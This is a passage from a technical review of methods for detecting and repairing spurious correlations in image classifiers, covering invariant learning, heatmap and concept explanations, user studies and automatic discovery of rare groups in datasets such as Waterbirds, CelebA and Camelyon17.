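Lin and colleagues proved that both conditions are also necessary for ZIN, which discards core attributes if Z fails the stability condition and keeps a spurious one if Z fails the exposure condition. The proofs also assume that the network is flexible enough and that each attribute adds some information about the label. They cover choosing among known attributes and separating linear mixtures of them, but not general neural networks.

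The label cannot serve as Z, because the function could then put each class in its own environment and make every attribute look unstable. EIIL can do the same, since it assigns each training image to an environment separately. A treatment record would be a bad choice for X-rays because treatment follows from the diagnosis. Even the hospital may be a bad choice if one hospital has far more pneumonia than another for reasons the image doesn't show.

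A simulation tested these conditions. It used numbers in place of images and gave each example a position on a map. The strength of the spurious correlation changed along one direction of the map but not the other. Standard training reached 16.6% accuracy in the worst test environment. ZIN's results depended on what it used to split the data:

| Information used as Z | Accuracy in the worst test environment |
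|---|---|
| Both map coordinates | 77.3% |
| Only the coordinate along which the correlation changed | 77.2% |
| Only the other coordinate | 16.8% |
| The input attributes, with no extra information | 26.0% |
| The input attributes and the label | 58.9% |

The useless coordinate left ZIN no better than standard training, so having metadata is not enough.

The results on real data are less dramatic. One experiment tested recognition of smiling faces in CelebA, with gender as the spurious attribute. Standard training reached a worst-case accuracy of 47.6% and EIIL 50.5%. ZIN reached 47.6% with one other annotated attribute as Z, 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. The seven included "young", "eyeglasses" and "high cheekbones". Smiling lifts the cheeks, so "high cheekbones" arguably breaks the stability condition. People also had to supply these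 annotations.

In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to identify land cover, such as grassland, using satellite measurements from outside Africa, then tested them on measurements from Africa. Standard training reached 58.3%, EIIL 64.8%, and ZIN 66.1% when given location and 62.5% when given climate. They think climate did worse because it carries information about the land cover itself. EIIL came close to the best result without any extra information, so its assumption probably held fairly well here.

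### Choosing records and checking that they differ enough

Someone still has to choose Z using knowledge of how the data arose. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, try to remove this step by searching the inputs for attributes that are independent of the label. A program can check this independence, whereas the stability condition depends on the unknown core attributes.

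They prove that independence from the label guarantees the stability condition under an assumption called faithfulness, which means that no two causal influences happen to cancel out. For example, the time of day might be unrelated to whether a picture shows a waterbird but affect how often waterbirds appear on water. This result does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because it adds assumptions about the process. It also requires a third kind of attribute, independent of the label but related to the spurious attributes. The shape and colour example has no such attribute, so the method could not solve it.

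Even recorded environments may not show which attribute is spurious. In simulations with two attributes, *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives cases where two environments are consistent with two possible sets of core attributes, and adding a third rules one out. According to Zhou and colleagues, how much the environments differ matters more than how many there are.

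They suggest checking the environments before blaming an algorithm for failing. The check takes each attribute's correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. If the median difference across attributes is small, the environments may be too alike to reveal which attributes are spurious.

### Pretrained models as a source of information

The theorem shows that a method needs some information or assumption beyond the images and labels, but neither has to come from a person. For example, the location of a satellite image can be recorded automatically. A model trained on other data may also supply information that the training set lacks.

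Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, use several pretrained networks to propose splits, because a spurious attribute may be mixed up with other differences in one network's embeddings but stand out in another's. Each network divides every class into images closest to the average of their own class and outlying images closer to another class. The program then tests each split on the classifier being repaired. It shrinks the differences between the two parts and keeps the outlying images that move back to their own class.

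This test helps to show whether an attribute affects the classifier, but not whether it is spurious. The pretrained networks would respond in the same way to Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, so they could not show whether shape or colour is spurious either. They help by making more attributes visible. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, 2026) similarly uses concepts from a pretrained image generator to identify spurious attributes without attribute labels.

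In the theorem, the labels are only codes such as 0 and 1, so a model that also reads the class names has more information. A language model can infer that shape is core if the classes are called "digits 0–4" and "digits 5–9", or that colour is core if they are called "red" and "green". Choi and Lim already use class names this way when they measure how much each concept matters for recognising a class.

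## Can explanations reveal an attribute nobody suspects?

Explanations such as heatmaps draw on the trained classifier, not just the images and labels, so they can suggest which attributes it relies on. A person then decides which of those are spurious. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* cites the two usual success stories, the source tag on horse pictures and the snow behind wolves, but the researchers in the wolf experiment had deliberately introduced the snow themselves. Researchers disagree on whether explanations help someone who doesn't already suspect an attribute.

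### Classifiers with a planted attribute

The main evidence against explanations comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. To make a faulty classifier, they added one of three attributes to the training images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background. For example, they added the tag to the hand X-rays of children before puberty.

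They used a spurious score to confirm that a classifier relied on an attribute. To compute it, they took images that lacked the attribute and that the classifier did not assign to the marked class, added the attribute, and measured how often the prediction changed to the marked class. They called a classifier faulty if its score was above 0.85 for one of the attributes, and normal if its score was below 0.1 for all three attributes and every class.

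They then tested three kinds of explanation:

- **Heatmaps.** They used four methods based on the slope of the class score with respect to each pixel: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.
- **Concept activation vectors.** As in *Discover and Cure*, a direction in the network's activations stands for each concept that a person has chosen. A program called TCAV measures how much a class score changes along that direction.
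- **Training-image rankings.** A program estimates which training images most influenced the prediction for a given test image.

They measured heatmap similarity with SSIM, which compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images and equals 1 if they are identical. The table gives the results for the tag in all three tasks. The "ideal" heatmap highlights only the tag.

| Question | Heatmaps compared | Three methods | Guided backpropagation |
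|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap show a known tag? | Faulty classifier and ideal, on images with the tag | 0.47–0.79 | 0.76–0.88 |
| Would an unknown tag go unnoticed? | Faulty and normal classifier, on images without the tag | 0.32–0.42 | 0.64–0.75 |
| Does the heatmap raise a false alarm? | Normal classifier and ideal, on images with the tag | 0.41–0.77 | 0.61–0.81 |

A high value is good in the first row but bad in the second, because a developer who sees the same heatmap from a faulty classifier as from a normal one has no reason to suspect a fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps can confirm a visible attribute that someone already suspects but cannot reveal an unknown one. For the blurred background, the first comparison gave only 0.13 to 0.35, so the heatmaps did not show the blur even to someone who knew about it.

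### Weak similarity and the missing comparison

On the paper's scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. Only the figures for guided backpropagation support the conclusion, because the faulty and normal classifiers produced fairly similar heatmaps under that method. The other three methods scored 0.32 to 0.42, which means the two classifiers' heatmaps looked quite different, even on images without the tag.

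That difference does not show that a developer would notice a fault, because heatmaps also vary between equally good classifiers. Adebayo and colleagues did not compare two normal classifiers, although they could have, since they trained five classifiers of each kind from different random starting points.

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, trained the same type of network twice on the same chest X-rays. The two networks' SmoothGrad heatmaps had an average similarity of 0.176 for collapsed lung and 0.270 for pneumonia. Both values are lower than the 0.33 to 0.41 that Adebayo and colleagues found between faulty and normal classifiers with SmoothGrad. The numbers aren't directly comparable because the images and networks were different, but weak similarity alone doesn't indicate a fault.

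The missing figure can't be taken from another study either, because results vary from task to task. Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or noise?*, compared heatmaps for electrocardiograms, the traces of a heart's electrical activity, using ten networks per diagnosis that differed only in their random starting weights. The average correlation was between 0.41 and 0.65 for most methods. SmoothGrad was the most consistent method, at 0.82, but it was the least consistent in both X-ray tasks. The results in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, which used photographs of the eye, also depended on the type of network.

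### Known attributes and attributes that are in the picture

The tests for known and unknown attributes differ in whether the images contain the tag, which in practice is separate from whether the developer suspects it. A developer who has never thought about hospital tags will still come across them when looking through heatmaps of the training images. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the blue stripes on the aeroplane pictures this way, though nobody had suspected them. Adebayo and colleagues also mention this route, but a similarity score cannot measure whether someone would notice a highlighted tag they weren't expecting.

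False alarms are a serious problem because the heatmaps of normal classifiers highlighted the tag too. Across the twelve combinations of task and method, the faulty classifier's heatmap was on average only 0.08 closer to the ideal than the normal classifier's. For dog breeds with the plain gradient, the normal classifier's heatmap was closer, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore only a candidate spurious attribute, and a developer still has to remove it and see whether the prediction changes.

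### Concepts and influential training images

TCAV gave fewer false alarms. For the hand X-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested the planted attributes alongside parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects to estimate bone age, such as the wrist and finger joints. When they tested specifically for the tag or stripes, TCAV detected that the faulty classifier relied on them, but it had trouble detecting reliance on the blur.

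To simulate an unknown attribute, they compared faulty and normal classifiers using only the parts of the hand as concepts, and found no statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than showing that the difference is small, but the result is plausible because TCAV tests only the concepts someone chooses. They also tested a variant that uses segments of the images as concepts, so that nobody has to name any. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

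The training-image rankings also helped only if the developer chose the right test image. For an X-ray with a tag, a faulty classifier's ranking put more tagged training images at the top, but a developer has to pick a tagged X-ray and notice what the top images share. A standard quality score for such rankings, the fraction of top images in the same class as the test image, was higher for faulty classifiers, so a developer who relied on it would trust them more.

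### What 200 users made of the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend each dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious attributes. The table gives the median ratings.

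| What users saw | Uninformed: normal | Uninformed: faulty | Informed: normal | Informed: faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Uninformed users who saw explanations gave the faulty classifiers a median rating of 3, while those who saw only predictions gave them 4. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant for all three kinds of explanation. It emphasises, however, that uninformed users did not reject the faulty classifiers with any kind of explanation, and that informed users rejected them only with TCAV. Both statements are correct if rejection means a median below 3.

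Part of that drop may be general distrust. Users who saw influential training images also gave normal classifiers a 3, so these explanations did not help them tell faulty classifiers from normal ones. Heatmaps and concepts did better, because uninformed users who saw them rated faulty classifiers one point below normal ones. These users evidently noticed something in the explanations, although their ratings do not show whether anyone identified the attribute.

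Ratings are also a poor measure because people may call a classifier fit for use even when they know it is biased, as Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) found in pilot studies reported in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* A rating of 3 or 4 could come from someone who had spotted the tag and did not mind it. In the table, informed users who saw only predictions even preferred the faulty classifiers to the normal ones.

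Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had used the same rating scale with 54 people and classifiers that relied on the background. The median ratings for three heatmap methods were 2, 2 and 3 with these classifiers, and 4, 4 and 3 with normal ones. Most users of the faulty classifiers said that the heatmap did not highlight the part they expected. These users may have been more critical because a background covers much more of the picture than a tag does.

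### Asking people to predict the classifier

Asking people to predict what the classifier will do is a better test of their understanding. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran this test with 242 participants, using the huskies and wolves again and a network trained to rely on the background. In each of three rounds, participants saw five images with the network's predictions, then predicted how it would classify seven new images shown without explanations. The network was wrong on half of the images, so anyone who only recognised the animals would do badly.

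After the last round, people who had seen no explanations predicted the network's output correctly 62.9% of the time. Those who had seen heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions, were right 84.1% of the time. A third group, shown maps that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network, scored 61.4%, so an extra picture alone did not help. This experiment includes the comparison groups that the original wolf study lacked, and it is good evidence that heatmaps can teach people about a visible attribute.

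But none of the six heatmap methods helped significantly in a harder case, pictures of kit foxes and red foxes, which an ordinary ImageNet network often confused. Colin and colleagues attribute this to a known limit of heatmaps, which show where to look but not whether shape, size or colour matters there.

Sixt and colleagues tested attributes that overlap in this way. They invented two kinds of block animal that differ in the position of their legs, and trained a network on pictures in which colour and block shape were also correlated with the class. They then asked 240 people to judge which of five attributes the network used. One group saw 50 pictures sorted by the network's output, with no explanation. Another saw counterfactual images, which a program had altered to change the output, and a third saw automatically discovered concepts with the relevant regions highlighted.

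| What users saw | All five attributes | Colour (used by the network) | Background (not used) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted pictures | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Automatic concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The figures are percentages of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%. Counterfactual images helped people find the colour bias, but they also led to more false alarms about the background, because the program had changed it slightly along with everything else. Participants who saw the concepts did worse than guessing. Highlighting on an animal could refer to its colour, shape or posture, and many participants did not know how to interpret it.

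Explanations should have to do better than the sorted pictures, which take almost no effort to make. Overall, the counterfactual images were not significantly better. But the participants chose from a list of five attributes, so nobody had to think of one unaided. Participants in other studies get even more help. The instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) describe the wolves and the snow before asking participants to remove spurious concepts.

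### A classifier in place of the reader

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly to Adebayo and colleagues, arguing that SSIM is hard to interpret. They demonstrate this with heatmaps they constructed. In the comparison for unknown attributes, ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and pure noise scored 0.996, so SSIM did not distinguish a perfect explanation from a useless one. Adebayo and colleagues report a similarity near zero for random images, so the score must depend on how SSIM is computed. Its formula includes small constants that prevent division by zero, and these push the score towards 1 when the values in both heatmaps are small.

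Their own measure asks whether a program can tell from an explanation that a classifier is faulty:

1. For each planted attribute, train 100 faulty and 100 normal classifiers from different random starting points.
2. Produce explanations from 70 of each, and train a second network, the detector, to tell which explanations came from faulty classifiers.
3. Test the detector on explanations from the remaining 30 of each.

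The score is the detector's accuracy, so 50% means that it found no usable information. In theory, the detector's loss could serve instead. The lowest loss that any detector can reach is

ℓ = 1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations, a measure that runs from 0 if they are distributed identically to 1 if they never overlap. Real detectors usually fall short of that optimum, so Cardozo and colleagues use accuracy.

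The tests used two collections of simple computer-generated images, dSprites and 3dshapes, with a small square, a stripe or noise as the planted attribute. The table gives the detector's accuracy when given heatmaps. The "unrelated images" neither contain the attribute nor belong to the class it marks.

| Attribute | dSprites, all images | dSprites, unrelated images | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, unrelated images |
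|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 79.9% | 59.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83.1% | 68.9% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 71.7% | 61.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

Rankings of influential training images gave 67.5% to 88.7% over all images, and concepts gave 56.9% to 74.4%. The results for unrelated images are the most surprising, since they have no square or stripe for a heatmap to highlight. Learning to use the attribute apparently changes how a network responds even to images unrelated to it.

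This result shows that explanations can contain information about an attribute even when the images lack it, but not that a person could use that information. Cardozo and colleagues say that the heatmaps of the unrelated 3dshapes images contain no obvious sign that a human could recognise. The detector learned from the explanations of 140 classifiers, each labelled as faulty or normal, whereas a developer usually has one classifier and no label.

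The detector was also trained and tested on the same attributes. Before it was tested on classifiers that relied on a stripe, for example, it was trained on other classifiers that relied on the same stripe. A developer would therefore have to know the attribute before building such a detector. A fairer test would train the detector on classifiers that relied on squares or stripes and test it on classifiers that relied on noise. Even a detector that passed this test would only indicate that something was wrong, and someone would still have to find out what.

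### Comparing heatmaps to locate what people cannot see

Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, also let a program read the heatmaps, but theirs reports where in the image the evidence lies. Their method, OSCAR, is meant for attributes such as a patient's sex, which networks can often recognise in a medical scan when doctors generally can't. It works as follows:

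1. Train two more networks besides the one under examination. One learns the same task from data in which the attribute is balanced across the classes, and the other learns to predict the attribute itself.
2. Make a heatmap for every test image with each of the three networks. Divide the heatmaps into regions, such as the squares of a grid, and rank the regions by their average relevance.
3. Take the median rank of each region over all test images, which gives one ranking per network.
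4. Measure how far the examined network's ranking agrees with the attribute network's, beyond what the balanced network explains.

The fourth step uses a partial correlation. If r(T,A) is the correlation between the rankings of the examined network T and the attribute network A, and B is the balanced network, then

r(T,A | B) = [r(T,A) − r(T,B) · r(A,B)] / √[(1 − r(T,B)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)].

OSCAR needs the balanced network because any two networks may rely on the middle of a chest X-ray. The partial correlation is high only if the examined network differs from the balanced one in the same regions as the attribute network does. OSCAR therefore compares the examined network with a better classifier, and a developer reading a single heatmap doesn't have that comparison.

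In one experiment, the networks' task was to detect fluid around the lungs. The examined network was trained on 4,975 X-rays of women with fluid, 4,975 of men without it, and only 25 each of women without fluid and men with it. The partial correlation was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the type of network and the regions. It was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in CelebA, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans.

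A high correlation would mean little if it appeared for every network, so Achara and colleagues added exceptions to the CelebA and X-ray training data, up to 2,000 in each of the two small groups. Worst-group accuracy rose and the partial correlation fell, towards zero for X-rays and below zero for CelebA. But a simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the balanced X-ray network (AUC 0.909) almost as well as from the skewed one (0.924). A network can therefore represent an attribute without relying on it much.

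They also tested OSCAR's maps by weakening the network's response in the regions marked as suspicious. On CelebA, this raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy from 20.8% to 74.8%, while shuffled maps left it at 21.1% on average. On chest X-rays, it rose only from 25.9% to 30.3%, and with another type of network it fell slightly. The signs of sex seem to be spread across the whole X-ray, and fluid doesn't always collect in the same place, so the maps were least useful for the kind of attribute people most need help with.

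OSCAR also requires someone to suspect the attribute, because training the extra networks requires every training image to be labelled for it. A hospital could run the method for every attribute it records, such as age, scanner and department, and might find that the classifier relies on one that nobody had thought likely to matter. The method would not detect an attribute missing from the records. The images must also be roughly aligned, which is true of X-rays and cropped faces but not of most photographs.

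### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these studies tested whether people who haven't been told about a spurious attribute can name it from explanations of ordinary training images. An experiment could test this by combining parts of their designs. The researchers would plant attributes of varying visibility, such as a tag, a change in the object's colour and a faint blur, and use the spurious score to confirm which classifiers rely on them. They would train several faulty and several normal classifiers for each task, so that differences due to random starting points are not mistaken for faults.

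The participants should be people who would do this work, such as developers or radiologists. Nobody would tell them that a classifier might be faulty or give them a list of attributes. They would see training images in which the attribute is as common as in practice, including cases where only one image in a hundred has it. One group would see sorted pictures with predictions, as in the study by Sixt and colleagues, and other groups would spend the same length of time with individual heatmaps, clustered heatmaps or concepts. Another group would see heatmaps after a warning about the attribute. A separate comparison could replace the human reader with an AI agent that tests hypotheses.

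Participants would write down what they think the classifier uses, then predict its answers on pairs of images that differ only in the planted attribute. The study would also have to include normal classifiers, because otherwise a participant who reported a fault every time would get a perfect score. If uninformed people with heatmaps named more of the planted attributes than those with sorted pictures, without more false alarms, then explanations can reveal attributes nobody suspects. If only the warned group did better, Adebayo and colleagues would be right that explanations mainly confirm a suspicion.

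Such an experiment is affordable, at least with lay participants. Sixt and colleagues recruited 80 people per group and estimate that comparing one kind of explanation with sorted pictures would cost about £1,400. With groups of that size, the experiment would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40% in the share of people who name the attribute. Radiologists would cost far more, but their answers are the ones that matter when the attribute is a tag on an X-ray.

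## Do automatically found groups hold up when counterexamples are rare?

In Waterbirds, the 240 training images with mismatched backgrounds are the only evidence in the training set that background does not determine the class. In a set of 800 images where the background rule held for 98%, only 16 images would contradict it, eight in each class. A grouping algorithm would have to pick those eight out of 400 images of the same class, and a network could memorise them.

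Developers also need counterexamples to check a repaired classifier. With two validation images in a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that recognises 40% of such images in general has a 16% chance of getting both right. Among 20 unrelated classifiers of this quality, the chance that at least one scores 100% on the group is 97%.

In their April 2026 *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Ole Delzer and Sidney Bender chose these conditions to imitate medical projects, where data are scarce and the validation set has the same correlation as the training set.

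### Five datasets with few counterexamples

They used five datasets with two classes each:

- **Squares:** artificial images of a small red square. The class is whether the square is dark or bright, and the spurious attribute is the brightness of the background.
- **CelebA Smiling:** faces with an added watermark, which is usually bolder on smiling faces.
- **CelebA Blond:** hair colour, with gender as the spurious attribute.
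- **Camelyon17:** microscope images of healthy tissue and breast cancer metastases from two hospitals, whose images differ in colour.
- **Follicles:** ovarian follicles at an early or a growing stage. The stage depends on the layers of cells around the follicle, and the spurious attribute is its size.

They made two versions of each of the first four, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the attribute matches the class in 98% of the images, which leaves eight training and two validation counterexamples per class. In the asymmetric version, one class is split evenly and only the other has a rare group. They did not change Follicles, whose smallest group has 93 training images.

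Standard training produced badly biased classifiers. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly and reached 97.5% accuracy on the validation set, but only 1.8% in the worst group of a balanced test set.

### Where the clusters matched the true groups

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, to mark the spurious attribute in the training and validation images. The table shows how well this worked for the rare groups. The last column is calculated from the study's reported sizes and accuracies.

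| Dataset | Rare group | True size | Images SpRAy assigned to it | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| | Bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | Bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | Not smiling, bold watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| | Smiling, faint watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
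| Camelyon17, symmetric | Healthy, less common hospital | 10 | no usable clusters | – |
| | Cancer, less common hospital | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | Cancer, less common hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | Early stage, large | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| | Growing, small | 114 | 145 | 92 |

For asymmetric Smiling and both versions of Blond, they obtained no usable labels at all.

SpRAy can evidently isolate ten images among 500 when the attribute is as simple as a bright background. It does much worse with complex attributes. Gender involves many smaller facial features, such as a beard, make-up or the shape of the eyebrows, so the heatmaps of the few blond men may have little in common. The watermark result surprised the researchers because SpRAy was known for finding a source tag. But that tag was either present or absent, while every face here had a watermark and only its boldness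 varied.

Automatically found groups can also fail when counterexamples are common. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the two hospitals supplied equal numbers of healthy images, but only about two-thirds of the marks in that class were correct, compared with half for guessing.

Small groups also make it more likely that some other attribute matches the class by chance. A few Camelyon17 images, all in the healthy class, had a black bar across them, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of the colour. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. These count as failures in the study because SpRAy missed the attribute under test, but a developer looking for unknown spurious attributes might want to know about the bar. The researchers had no labels for the bar or the background colour, so they could not check how much these attributes affected the classifier.

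### Repair with true and with inferred labels

To see how much the errors matter, Delzer and Bender ran four repair methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with SpRAy's. The methods were Group DRO, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), P-ClArC and RR-ClArC. DFR retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from each group. P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that represents the spurious attribute and removes it, while RR-ClArC trains the network to respond less to that direction.

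The table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies on test images, first with true labels and then with SpRAy's.

| Dataset | No repair | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 52.1 / 52.1 | 61.3 / 64.2 | 78.6 / 76.1 | 79.6 / 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 73.9 / 68.8 | 77.1 / 76.8 | 85.2 / 76.2 | 92.4 / 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 57.5 / 54.0 | 56.3 / 59.6 | 65.9 / 64.6 | 68.7 / 57.0 |
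| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 81.8 / 77.5 | 81.0 / 77.0 | 81.5 / 76.5 | 75.1 / 75.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 82.7 / 76.1 | 79.2 / 73.5 | 76.6 / 78.3 | 79.8 / 68.8 |

On average across the table, true labels raised accuracy by 10.6 points and SpRAy's inferred labels raised it by 7.8, about three quarters as much. But these averages cover only five of the nine versions, those for which SpRAy gave usable labels in both classes.

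Individual comparisons are unreliable. On symmetric Squares, the two sets of labels were almost identical, yet RR-ClArC's worst-group accuracy was 53.6% with the true labels and 75.2% with SpRAy's. The researchers blame the validation set, which they used to choose each method's settings by average group accuracy. With two images in a rare group, a single image changes that average by 12.5 points. On Follicles with SpRAy's labels, they found that picking the RR-ClArC classifier with the best validation score was about as good as picking one at random.

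### How much a person had to choose

Someone who did not know the spurious attribute would probably have got worse labels. Delzer and Bender tried heatmaps from different layers and found that the best layer varied by dataset. For Squares, a middle layer separated bright from dark backgrounds better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last two layers before the output. They also varied the number of eigenvectors and how they condensed the heatmaps. A heatmap's appearance did not reliably predict the quality of its clusters, because some clear heatmaps produced useless clusters and some poor ones produced good clusters.

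Three of the four automatic clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, and the fourth did so only occasionally, so the researchers plotted the images in two dimensions and drew the cluster boundaries by hand. One of the two plotting methods often split the large group into several pieces, which could mislead anyone who did not know how many groups to expect. The researchers doubt that a person without prior knowledge of the attribute could reproduce their results.

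### Group labels in the validation set

*Just Train Twice* and similar methods train without group labels but still use them to choose their settings, such as how long to train. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues also chose the settings by average validation accuracy, which needs no group labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set.

| Method | Waterbirds, with group labels | Waterbirds, without | CelebA, with group labels | CelebA, without |
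|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| *Learning from Failure* | 78.0% | 44.1% | 77.2% | 24.4% |

These drops are larger than those Pezeshki and colleagues measured for *Just Train Twice*. Without group labels, both methods did worse than the 72.6% and 47.2% that Liu and colleagues report for standard training. However, Liu and colleagues had used group labels to tune standard training too. Tuning for average accuracy typically favoured longer training and weaker limits on the size of the network's weights, both of which make it easier for the network to memorise exceptions.

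The number of labels can be small. *Just Train Twice* reached 86.9% on Waterbirds with a tenth of the validation set, 119 images. With a twentieth it fell to 76.0%, and a random sample of that size would contain only about seven waterbirds on land. But labelling the groups requires already knowing the spurious correlation, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the score of a method tuned with these labels is little evidence of whether it would find an unknown one.

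Recent papers are more open about this. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) lists *Just Train Twice* and EIIL as methods supervised by validation groups. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final version of every method it compares, including those trained without group labels.

### Choosing a classifier without group labels

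One alternative is to let an algorithm guess the validation groups as well. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (2023) trains a deliberately biased classifier and uses its predictions in place of the spurious attribute. With K classes, it sorts the validation images into K² cells, one for each pair of true label y and biased prediction b, and scores a candidate classifier by

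(1/K²) · Σ (accuracy in cell (y, b)).

A waterbird that the biased classifier misclassifies as a landbird is probably on land, so the score gives these birds as much weight as the more common ones.

*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (2024) divides images into regions, groups similar regions into concepts, and treats each combination of class and concept as a pseudo-group. On CelebA, the method's worst-group accuracy was 89.2% when these pseudo-groups were used to decide when to stop training, 88.0% when human group labels were used, and 81.1% when average accuracy was used. According to the paper, the method should work best when concepts occupy separate parts of the image, as birds and backgrounds do.

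*NeuronTune* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) reports an even better result on Waterbirds. For each class, they compare a neuron's median activation on misclassified images with its median on correctly classified ones. They switch off neurons that respond more strongly to the misclassified images, then retrain the last layer. To choose the final classifier, they add up the sizes of these differences over all neurons and classes and pick the classifier with the highest total. This needs no group labels, and worst-group accuracy reached 92.2%, about the same as the 92.4% they list for DFR, which uses group labels.

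So finding groups automatically still requires counterexamples, though not hidden labels. Zheng and colleagues used the validation images to look for biased neurons. When they used the training images instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 78.0% on Waterbirds and from 83.1% to 58.5% on CelebA. They attribute this to the network having memorised its training data. The Waterbirds validation set is also unusually helpful because half of its 1,199 images are counterexamples. At the training set's rates, it would have about 60, including 14 waterbirds on land.

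Two other papers mention this condition. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) concludes from a test on Waterbirds that its method can do well without validation group labels when the validation images are representative of the test images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) notes that an earlier label-free method implicitly needs enough minority examples in the validation set. Delzer and Bender's datasets have two counterexamples per rare group, so these selection scores would be about as noisy there as the ones Delzer and Bender used.

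### Whether people draw the right conclusions

Even a well-made group is of limited use until someone works out what its images have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this step for slice discovery. Slice discovery algorithms look for slices, which are sets of images that share a describable property and on which a model does badly, without using group labels.

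The researchers trained a network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without planting any faults. Two algorithms, Domino and PlaneSpot, each produced 20 slices, or sets, of photographs of aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis or broccoli. For comparison, another 20 sets contained random photographs in which the network had missed the object. Fifteen computer science students each saw 20 images from each of 12 sets and described in words where the network underperformed.

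To check each description, the researchers searched for other photographs that matched it and measured the network's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than on photographs of the object in general.

| What people saw | Correct hypotheses | Images that fit the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random failures | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
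| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random failures was statistically significant. People found both algorithms' slices easier to describe than random failures, but hypotheses that fit more of the images were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for all of the algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms tend to select images the model got wrong. A slice may therefore show several failures in snow even if the model classifies most snowy pictures correctly.

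People also disagreed about what they saw. All three people who looked at a slice gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the slices, and all three gave different descriptions for 30%.

The study probably provides the least evidence about rare attributes, because the researchers had to leave out 44 of the 180 hypotheses after finding fewer than 15 matching photographs for each. A correct hypothesis also need not involve a spurious attribute. For example, broccoli on pizza may be hard to recognise simply because it is covered in cheese.

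### Newer tools and artificial counterexamples

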